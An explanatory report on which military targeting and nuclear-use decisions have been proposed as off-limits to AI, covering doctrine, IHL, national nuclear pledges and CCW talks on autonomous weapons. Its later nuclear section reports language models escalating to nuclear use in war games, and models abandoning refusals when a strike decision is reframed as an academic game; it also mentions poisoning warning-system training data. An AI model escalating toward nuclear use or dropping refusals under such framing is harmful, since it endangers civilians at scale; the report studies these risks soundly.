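# Red lines for AI in battle management: which military decisions have been proposed as off-limits to automation

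## How a strike is decided and where limits could fall

Battle management means directing forces during combat, which includes tracking what is happening, choosing targets, assigning weapons to them and ordering attacks. It is part of command and control, through which commanders plan operations, give orders and monitor the results. Staffs have used computers for parts of this work for decades. Armed forces now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise objects in drone video, nominate and rank targets, propose weapons and, in some systems, carry out the attack. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) describes this as a move from AI inside individual weapons to AI in the planning and command of whole operations. Governments, humanitarian organisations, campaigners, legislators and AI companies have responded by proposing "red lines", meaning decisions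 in war that nobody should hand to a machine.

A model the US Air Force developed in 2022 divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. One of the 13, "perceive actionable entity", is the decision whether an object of interest should become a target. The next, "match effectors", is the choice of weapon. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an official account, explains the targeting decision as working out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable. A solicitation carried by BidNet Direct describes the weapon decision as ranking the units or weapons that "can and may" achieve an effect. Both descriptions include what is permitted, so the Air Force wants software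 to speed up some judgments about rules as well as calculations, rather than leaving all the rules to a commander or a lawyer.

The Air Force's early tests explain the interest in this software. In the first, in 2025, air battle managers worked through a simulated fight with their ordinary tools and then a similar one with prototype software. Henley quotes the colonel in charge as saying that average decision time fell seven-fold, the software produced three times as many valid solutions, and its errors were "on par with human error". Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* says that after a second test that August, the Air Force reported recommendations in under ten seconds and 30 times as many options as human-only teams produced. These are the Air Force's own initial figures. In the first test, the managers did the unaided run first, so practice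 may account for some of the gain. If "on par" means an equal error *rate*, many more recommendations would also mean many more wrong ones.

The Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, included in its AI strategy a project named Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* gives the project's purpose as shortening the time between receiving intelligence and giving commanders options.

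### The targeting cycle

"Kill chain" is the colloquial name for a sequence of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The list goes back to a 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts.

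The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (November 2021) uses the six steps for "dynamic" targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during the day's fighting. Staffs plan against known targets three or four days ahead, but they may have only minutes to act on a dynamic target.

In the *find* step, commanders decide what their sensors should look for and where, and then a sensor or an analyst detects something that meets the criteria. Software can search far more video, radar data and intercepted radio traffic for vehicles, weapons or soldiers than analysts could, but anything detected at this step is only a possible target.

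To *fix* the candidate, the staff turn more sensors on it, confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough to attack. Software merges the reports from different sensors and proposes a classification, such as an enemy lorry. Italy attached a reservation to the targeting doctrine of NATO (2016), insisting that in dynamic targeting positive identification always happens at this step.

To *track* is to keep the target in view. If the sensors lose it, the staff may have to fix it again, or even find it again. Software can follow an object from one sensor to the next and warn when the track breaks.

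The *target* step is often the longest. Staff check the proposed strike against the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders on when their units may use force) and the no-strike list. They estimate the harm to civilians and their property, match a weapon to the target and obtain approval. Software can propose the weapon, estimate the harm and rank the options, but an authorized person approves the strike.

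To *engage*, someone confirms again that the target is hostile, and the order goes to the weapon's operator, who must receive and understand it. Software may guide the weapon or carry out the engagement itself. To *assess*, the staff compare the result with the intended one and recommend a second strike if necessary. Software can help measure the damage.

Two features of this doctrine make limits hard to draw. First, the steps can overlap. The US Air Force advises commanders to run them in parallel to save time, and an armed drone that spots a target may find and fix it almost at once. Second, the authority to attack can be held at different levels. A commander can delegate it to a subordinate in the operations centre, or to an aircrew who must confirm that set criteria are met before releasing a weapon. For certain sensitive targets, the decision may belong to someone above the joint force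 commander. A rule that "a human must decide" would permit all these arrangements, even though the people deciding know very different things in each.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. UN texts use the term lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) and describe them similarly. A decision support system is software that gathers data or recommends targets or plans, while a person formally decides. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) place autonomous weapons at one stage of the targeting cycle, mission execution. They find decision support systems at almost every stage, from drawing up target lists to assessing damage.

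An autonomous weapon that mistakes a family car for a military one will attack it unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by decision support software does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. The remedies therefore differ. For the weapon, Blanchard and Bruun list limits on the type of target and on the duration and area of use, together with some means of stopping it. For the software, it matters most whether users can challenge or disregard the output. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue more generally that a criticism of one kind of military system will not always apply to another, and would like to drop the word "AI" from these debates as far as possible.

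Still, the distinction depends on how people use a system as well as on how engineers built it. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot air defence missile, which has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target that the system has selected, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages by itself. In manual mode the person is *in the loop* and must approve each engagement, so there is no strike if the operator does nothing. With a person *on the loop*, the system strikes unless the person stops it. A jammed radio link has the same effect as an operator who does nothing, and Wood and colleagues discuss weapons in which AI completes the last stretch of an attack after the operator has lost contact.

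Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee that the person controls the decision to strike. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement) can reduce the operator to passive approval, which effectively makes the decision support system an autonomous weapon. People still disagree about how much time, information and freedom to refuse an operator needs to have real control.

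### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in war, places three duties on those who plan or order an attack. States wrote these duties into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, and they are also binding under customary law.

*Distinction* is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects, not civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. If it is unclear whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must presume that they are.

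*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. It therefore permits some civilian deaths. Commanders must make this comparison from what they could know beforehand, even though harm and advantage have no common unit.

*Precautions* are the feasible steps to reduce harm: verifying the target, choosing a weapon and time that will spare more civilians, giving a warning where circumstances allow, and calling off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive.

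Blanchard and Bruun report that states broadly accept that people may rely on automated tools for parts of these judgements, but that people remain responsible. The difficulty is partly timing. The user of an autonomous weapon makes the legal assessment before switching the weapon on, and the battlefield may then change so much that the assessment no longer holds. An officer using decision support makes the assessment later, with more recent information, but may be relying on a probability they cannot check.

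### What makes a limit a red line

A red line is a limit meant to hold in all circumstances, whereas a condition can be weighed against military need. IHL contains both. The ban on aiming at civilians is a red line because no military advantage justifies an exception. Proportionality is entirely a matter of weighing, and the word "feasible" allows weighing in the duty to take precautions. Military no-strike lists also contain both kinds of limit. According to another reservation to NATO doctrine, attacking something on the list may violate the law, or only alliance policy or the rules of engagement, depending on why it is there. Political leaders can change their policy but cannot waive the law. A rule requiring "appropriate" human judgement is likewise a condition if less judgement may count as appropriate when time is short.

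The proposals draw their lines in five ways. A line *by function* reserves certain tasks for people. For example, software may search and recommend, but a person must select the target, or must fire. A line *by target* allows machines to attack missiles or tanks but not people. A line *by effect* excludes any weapon whose effects the user cannot foresee or limit, whatever its target. A line *by weapon* applies to particular weapons, most obviously nuclear ones. A line *by the human's role* sets requirements for the person, such as understanding the target, having time to think and being free to refuse, but does not specify what the machine may do.

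Some of these limits are easier to police than others. An inspector can tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one. It is much harder to establish whether an officer really thought about a target during the twenty seconds it was on the screen, and a log of mouse clicks is not enough to prove it. A limit based on the type of target is only as reliable as the sensor that distinguishes people from objects.

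A line also needs an instrument to carry it, and there are four main candidates:

- A *treaty* binds the states that join it. Most talks on autonomous weapons have taken place under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties decide by consensus, so a single determined state can block a text.
- A *statute* binds one country's forces until its legislature changes the law.
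- A *military directive* or doctrine reaches the people who do the work. Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, considers doctrine a suitable place to prohibit handing certain functions to AI. He could then find only one public document, a British one on unmanned aircraft, that addressed autonomy and called itself doctrine; it required human control over autonomous weapons. The ministry that issues such a text can also rewrite it.
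- A *company contract* can forbid the customer to use an AI model for certain purposes. It binds that customer for that product, and another supplier may offer looser terms.

### A column of vehicles near a town

An invented case shows where the five kinds of line would fall. At dusk, a surveillance drone detects fourteen vehicles on a road, heading towards a town eight kilometres away. The headquarters has a strike aircraft, a rocket battery and several loitering munitions (flying bombs that circle over an area until they find a target). Eight decisions follow before a weapon is released.

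1. **Does the column deserve attention?** (Find.) Software flags it among several hundred detections that evening. Most lines by function leave this sorting to the machine, although nobody will ever look at what the machine discards.
2. **What is it?** (Fix.) The vehicles may be army lorries, buses full of families, or a mixture. The duty of distinction applies here, and so does a line *by target*. If machines may attack vehicles but not people, somebody has to say which of the two a lorry with thirty soldiers in the back is.
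3. **Is it still the same column?** (Track.) The drone loses it behind a wood for four minutes, and eleven vehicles come out. An honest answer may send the staff back to decision 2.
4. **Does it become a target, and ahead of which others?** (Target.) A line *by function* falls here if it reserves the selection of targets to people.
5. **Which weapon?** (Target.) A line *by weapon* falls here. Choosing the loitering munition may also mean choosing an autonomous weapon, which brings decision 8 forward.
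6. **What will the strike do to civilians?** (Target.) The staff estimate the harm on the road and in the town, and ask whether striking sooner, or with something smaller, would reduce it. This is the place of proportionality, of most precautions and of a line *by effect*.
7. **Does someone with authority approve?** (Target.) A line *by the human's role* falls mainly here, on what the approving officer knows, how long the officer has and whether a refusal is a practical possibility.
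8. **Release, hold or abort?** (Engage.) The column is now three kilometres from the town. A line *by function* falls here if it reserves firing to people. For a person on the loop, this is the last chance to intervene.

Suppose the commander had instead launched the loitering munitions an hour earlier, programmed to attack military lorries anywhere in a ten-kilometre square. The commander would have made decisions 4 to 7 for a type of target, before anyone had seen this column, and the munition would make decisions 2, 3 and 8 for these particular lorries. If the square included the edge of the town, the estimate in decision 6 would be a guess about that area at that hour, not about this strike. A rule that a person must fire would forbid this use of the munitions.

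The same rule does not restrict the other arrangement, in which software carries out decisions 1 to 6, an officer has twenty seconds for decision 7, and a sergeant presses the button to fire at decision 8. A person fires the weapon, but whether a person also selected the target at decision 4 depends on whether accepting a recommendation counts as selecting.

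## The decision to use nuclear weapons

The most widely endorsed red line is that a machine must not decide to use nuclear weapons. All five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have accepted some version of it. So have India and Pakistan, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet of July 2026. The red line applies to one type of weapon, so governments don't have to argue about which systems it covers. It reserves the decision to use that weapon for people, but a state can still automate much else in its nuclear forces.

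Leaders lose little by promising to keep this decision under human control, because the promise preserves a power that few of them would want to give up. Nuclear orders are also rare enough for one person to consider each one, unlike the hundreds of strikes in a conventional air campaign. And nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

Still, the association calls the consensus "broad but loose". Governments have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to apply the principle. The European Leadership Network (2025) reports that all five NPT nuclear powers are considering AI for their nuclear operations, including functions that might directly or indirectly affect a decision to use the weapons.

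### What each government promised

The promises differ mainly in how much of the process they cover. *Informing* a nuclear decision includes detecting an attack, judging whether the warning is real and drawing up the options. *Executing* it includes authenticating the leader's order, transmitting it and launching. The decision comes between these two stages and may take a few minutes.

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest of the national promises in August 2022, when they undertook in a joint paper for an NPT conference to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. That October the Biden administration's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* promised a human "in the loop" for the same actions, and applied this to ending nuclear use as well as starting it. Britain had made a vaguer promise in June,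 which left room for extensive use of AI, that "human political control" of its weapons would continue "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems".

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording does not cover the warning before the decision or the launch after it. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) finds it unclear whether either country has done anything in line with the statement.

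In section 1638 of the US defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared a policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of" the president's nuclear decisions. The policy covers only the execution of those decisions. Although it is in a statute, it does not prohibit any particular system.

In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, the Trump administration returned to the wider formula, promising to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it left out the words "all actions critical to". The new wording could be read as a stricter commitment, because it covers "all cases", or as a looser one that requires only a single person somewhere in the process.

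| Commitment | Words that set its reach | Covers informing? | Covers executing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control" | Unclear | Unclear |
| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" | Yes | Yes |
| US posture review, October 2022 | human "in the loop" for those actions | Yes | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | No |
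| US defence act, fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution" | No | Yes |
| China, November 2025 | humans take "ultimate responsibility" | Unclear | Unclear |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | No | No |
| US report to NPT conference, 2026 | "in all cases" | Yes | Yes |
| Russia, report to same conference | human judgement plays "a decisive role" | Unclear | Unclear |

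The United States also tried to get other governments to adopt the wider formula. The State Department included it in the first version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in February 2023, but the version that other governments joined that November contained no statement on nuclear weapons. The American commitment remained in the posture review, but governments that joined the declaration did not make the same commitment by doing so.

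The sentence reappeared at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in Seoul in September 2024. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported that about 60 of the 100 countries present adopted the summit's non-binding "Blueprint for Action". The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, but China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of 85 governments endorsed the final document, and this time the United States, like China, did not endorse it.

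### Why the nuclear powers rejected a UN text

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, proposed by Mexico, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which is not legally binding, demands "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems themselves, not only launch decisions. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily on how they carry those policies out.

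No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. A few states without nuclear weapons also opposed it. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists Argentina and Burundi among the "no" votes at the committee stage.

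None of these governments argued that a machine should be free to decide. France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, objected in its *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025) that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and repeated the three countries' 2022 promise. The resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as in verifying it, so the three governments presumably had military uses in mind. According to Mennesson and Harjani, Russia thought the discussion was premature until the nuclear powers had held one among themselves. Pakistan complained that the text neglected nuclear risks from AI outside command systems, and ignored differences in how nuclear states run those systems and what they disclose.

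The United States objected more bluntly to a different resolution, a general one on military AI. In its *Explanation of vote after the vote*, the delegation rejected "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The dispute over the nuclear text seems to have been about who writes the rule and how much of the command system it covers. Demanding oversight of the whole system invites questions about warning software and communications, which nuclear powers keep secret.

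Some supporters worried that a rule about who may use nuclear weapons could imply that someone may use them. Zimbabwe (2025) declared that it had not voted for a licence to use them.

The principle did no better at the NPT review conference of April and May 2026. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that a sentence on human control at first had unusually broad support, including from the Non-Aligned Movement, Switzerland and South Korea. Russia called it unnecessary, the drafters dropped it, and the conference ended without an agreed document. Sethi and Samudra infer that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. That may be too broad, because InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the language in earlier drafts. Russia had also objected in 2024 to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements,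 arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

The 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, none of which has nuclear weapons, made the same demand at a meeting in December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

### Warnings, option lists and orders given in advance

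The difference between informing and executing matters most in early warning. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, software separates it from other sources of heat, and officers pass the alarm upwards. *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimates that an American president might then have about ten minutes before the missiles explode. If an AI classifier determines whether the heat came from a missile, the Biden–Xi wording places no limit on it, since the president still decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 promise appears to require a person at this step, but not to require that the person can see anything except the classifier's output.

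The Soviet Union came close to disaster at this stage on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds.

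Petrov, who is often cited as proof that a human must control nuclear launch, had no power to launch weapons himself. His job was to inform his superiors. A government that promised human control only over the decision, or only over its execution, could replace him with software without breaking its promise. A promise like the one made in 2022 would protect his post, because it also covers informing the decision.

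It is harder to judge from one night how much a person in that post adds. Petrov drew on knowledge that was not in the satellite data. An engineer could have programmed the machine to doubt an attack by five missiles, but only after thinking of that case. But Petrov later put his confidence at about fifty-fifty, so another officer might have passed the alarm on. The leadership might still have disbelieved it. Better software might also produce fewer false alarms. Mennesson and Harjani doubt that anyone could be sure of this, because little data exists for training or testing a model on nuclear command, and a system that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. They add that an adversary could corrupt the training data so that the system ignores certain threats, and that the corruption might go unnoticed until a crisis.

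The shortage of time is partly a choice. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that, according to the posture review itself, American forces can withstand an initial attack. A president could therefore wait to see whether the warning was true.

The second test is a hypothetical case in which a language model drafts the president's courses of action from the night's intelligence, and a staff officer edits and signs the list. Humans still make the decision and carry it out, but the president is unlikely to choose an option that is not on the list, so the drafting is surely "critical to informing" the decision. Whether the officer's signature amounts to human control depends on what the officer had time to check, and automation bias makes checking less likely. In any case, each government judges for itself which actions are critical.

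Ordering retaliation in advance separates the decision to use nuclear weapons from its execution. President Eisenhower authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if they came under attack and could not reach him. This arrangement satisfies every text in the table because people act at each stage. A leader who instead instructed a machine to retaliate under set conditions could still claim to have made "the decision to use nuclear weapons", only earlier. The American promises on execution would rule out such an instruction.

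The Soviet system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, lay between these two arrangements. Most public knowledge of it comes from veterans such as Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on it. The leadership could switch it on in a crisis, and it would then use seismic, light and radiation sensors to check for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and test whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If it found explosions and no working links, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew across the country. Soviet designers had considered a version without the officers, but the leadership did not adopt it.

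Perimeter as built had a human in the loop for execution, so it would pass the test Congress set in 2024. Humans would have had much less of a role in informing the decision, because machines would have established nearly everything the officers knew, and the officers could not have asked anyone else. They would have been free to refuse to launch, but would have had little information on which to base that choice.

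One serious argument for such a system is that a leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even after his own death has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Perimeter may therefore have made a false alarm like the one Petrov faced less dangerous. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) also cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats can be more credible because they reduce human control. That gives a state a reason to automate the decision to launch, or to pretend that it has. However, a threat deters only those who know of it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

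### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne's study offers evidence of how current AI might behave in such a crisis. It follows work by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who found that several early language models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Payne had three models released in 2025, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

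On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them as verbal descriptions without numbers. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and only the side whose action it had replaced knew it was an accident.

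Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95% of the games. The next table shows the share of each model's appearances in which it reached each level. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so one appearance equals about seven percentage points.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
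|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Not every case of all-out war in the last column was a deliberate choice. Gemini chose it once. Both of GPT-5.2's cases came from the accident rule, which raised an already extreme choice to the maximum, although some of the paper's footnotes describe them as deliberate. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

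GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances in open-ended games, but in all of its appearances in games with a fixed final turn. Testing the model only without a deadline would therefore have given a badly misleading picture of it, which matters because a decision to use nuclear weapons may have to be made in ten minutes. Payne concedes, though, that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so differences in the scenarios' storylines may explain part of the gap.

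The study's design also limits what can be concluded from these rates. There were only 21 games, spread over seven scenarios. The models played heads of state in contests that always produced a winner, which may have encouraged them to treat a concession as a defeat. No people played the same games, so the figures cannot show that the models were more warlike than people would have been. Payne does cite a separate comparison by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

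A model's trained refusals may not be a reliable safeguard. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several of nine models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine took part once the researchers presented the choice as a move in an academic game, in which two invented countries compete for a resource called "oranium" and level 10 on a scale of pressure is a nuclear launch. A staff officer who described a real crisis as an exercise might get the same cooperation.

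The games undermine the assumption that language models are dependably reluctant to use nuclear weapons. They cannot be used to estimate how likely a real command system would be to launch, because they leave out the officers, procedures and physical safeguards between a recommendation and a launch. In Payne's games the models also made the decision themselves, the one role that governments have promised to keep for people. To learn how a model affects the decision when it only advises, researchers would have to give experienced officers the same crisis with and without its advice and compare their decisions.

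## Weapons whose effects cannot be foreseen or limited

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing a limit on autonomous conventional weapons based on their effects. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Without that knowledge, an attacker may have no basis for judging proportionality.

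The talks take place under the CCW, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols already cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties took up autonomous weapons in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has handled the subject since 2017. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* summarises them as holding that IHL applies in full and that people cannot delegate their responsibility to machines. At a review conference in 2021, most parties wanted to negotiate a treaty. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). In 2023 the parties gave the group the more modest task of agreeing by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be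 binding.

Most of the states involved favour a "two-tier approach", which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulate all the others.

### The draft of December 2025

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, was the version governments took into the final year. It was only a draft, and no part of it had consensus until the whole text did.

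The draft characterised a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The word "identify" was contentious. An earlier version had only "select and engage", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Adding "identify" narrows the category, because a weapon must then do all three things to count. A government could argue, for example, that a loitering munition carrying a library of enemy radar signals is not a LAWS, because its officers identified the targets when they loaded the library. To prevent this, the chair added a clause under which a weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets. Some observers at a consultation in January 2026 thought the clause inadequate, according to Acheson (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

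The draft contained four prohibitions:

- Nobody may ever use a LAWS that is inherently indiscriminate, that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, or that is otherwise incapable of complying with IHL.
- Nobody may use a LAWS if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" in the circumstances.
- Nobody may direct a LAWS at civilians or civilian objects.
- States shall not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, except the few they need for training and for developing countermeasures.

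The ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons concerns the weapon itself, so a government could apply it before any war. The rule on anticipated effects concerns each use, so the same weapon might be lawful over open sea and unlawful over a town. The draft did not specify how accurately a user must foresee the effects, and the IHL it referred to does not give a figure either.

For weapons that these prohibitions do not cover, the draft recommended limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapon may undertake by itself. It said states should also confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects, provide a way to deactivate it, and prevent it from "significantly" changing its own mission parameters. The draft used "should" for all of these measures and again gave no figures.

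Such limits could greatly reduce the risk of attacking civilians. Suppose a loitering munition mistakes one civilian lorry in 200 for an army lorry. If it searches for an hour over a road used by four civilian lorries, the chance that it attacks one of them is 1 − 0.995⁴, or about 2%. If the same munition, with the same software, searches for a day over a road used by 400, the chance is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 87%, unless it finds an army lorry first. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which may be wrong. If the munition always misidentifies one common model of lorry, the risk depends on how many of that model use the road that day, which the commander probably doesn't know.

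### What the group agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after a week of extensive changes to the text. Austria complained at a preparatory meeting a week later that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among those that weakened the text. The chair explained some of the cuts on 3 September, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) describes the draft he circulated in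 July.

The table compares the December draft with the changes that these accounts report.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Reported position in September 2026 | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | Systems that "can" identify, select and engage | Systems "capable of" it, with a clause on a "specific group of targets" | United Nations |
| Effects that the user cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Paragraph apparently kept | United Nations |
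| Manufacture, stockpiling, transfer | Prohibited, with an exception for training | Removed | United Nations |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References removed | Human Rights Watch |
| Law that applies | International law, "in particular IHL" | IHL only | Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed | Human Rights Watch |
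| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent | In the July draft, then removed | ICRC; Human Rights Watch |
| System changing its own mission parameters | No significant change without a person | Absent, according to France | United Nations |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Recommended | Absent, according to France; unresolved, according to the United States | United Nations |
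| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" | United Nations |

The paragraph on manufacture was dropped because some states rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties. He left the matter to future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the removal. Without that paragraph or the references to design and development, the prohibitions mainly concern use. A government could build and sell a weapon without going against this text, even if nobody could lawfully fire it.

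The rule on unforeseeable effects, paragraph 32 of the July draft, seems to have been kept. On the last afternoon, Türkiye listed paragraph 32 among those that states "must" follow. But the ICRC had read the rule together with the requirement of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which has been removed. Engineers would have known from those terms what to test. According to the chair, the agreed elements still require that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

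The delegations disagree about how much practical guidance remains. Italy praised measures that "concretely translate" human judgement and control, while Panama regretted that some guidance on applying them in practice was missing. Their statements do not show whether the full list of limits on target type, duration, area and engagements was kept.

Shortly before the group adopted the report, the chair explained how he read the new characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September. On his reading, a system counts because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The group had considered tests based on design or primary function but did not adopt them. He also distinguished a category of targets, such as enemy lorries, from a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular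 formation. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a category is a LAWS, which implies that a weapon sent against a particular formation may not be.

### Four weapons under the rule

The distinction between a category and a group matters for loitering munitions. In the invented example of the fourteen-vehicle column, if the staff have seen the column and send munitions against it, the attack probably falls outside the special rules on the chair's reading, even though the munitions select which vehicles to hit. But if two buses joined the column while the drone had lost sight of it, it is doubtful that the staff determined this group. General IHL still protects the passengers, but a government could say that the limits on LAWS do not apply.

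If the commander instead launches the munitions against army lorries anywhere in a ten-kilometre square, they clearly count as LAWS. If they search for one hour over a road closed to civilians, the commander can foresee the effects well enough. If the square includes part of the town, whether the commander can do so depends on what "anticipate" means. A commander with good test data could claim to have anticipated the harm as a probability, much as gunners know how widely their shells scatter. However, shells scatter around a point that somebody chose, whereas the munition could mistakenly hit any lorry in the square, and the commander cannot tell from the error rate whose lorry it will be. If knowing the odds is enough, the rule permits almost any thoroughly tested weapon, but if the commander must foresee roughly which objects are at risk, it rules out most long searches in populated areas.

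*A ship's missile defence* passes this test most easily. In automatic mode, a gun such as the American Phalanx fires at fast objects approaching the ship, within a short range and usually far from civilians. But during the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of decoy chaff that the battleship USS Missouri had released, and some rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody had anticipated that, but the gun's range limited the damage. Using the same gun in automatic mode in a busy harbour would be much harder to justify. Under the chair's reading, the Phalanx is a LAWS even when the crew fire it manually, because it can fire by itself.

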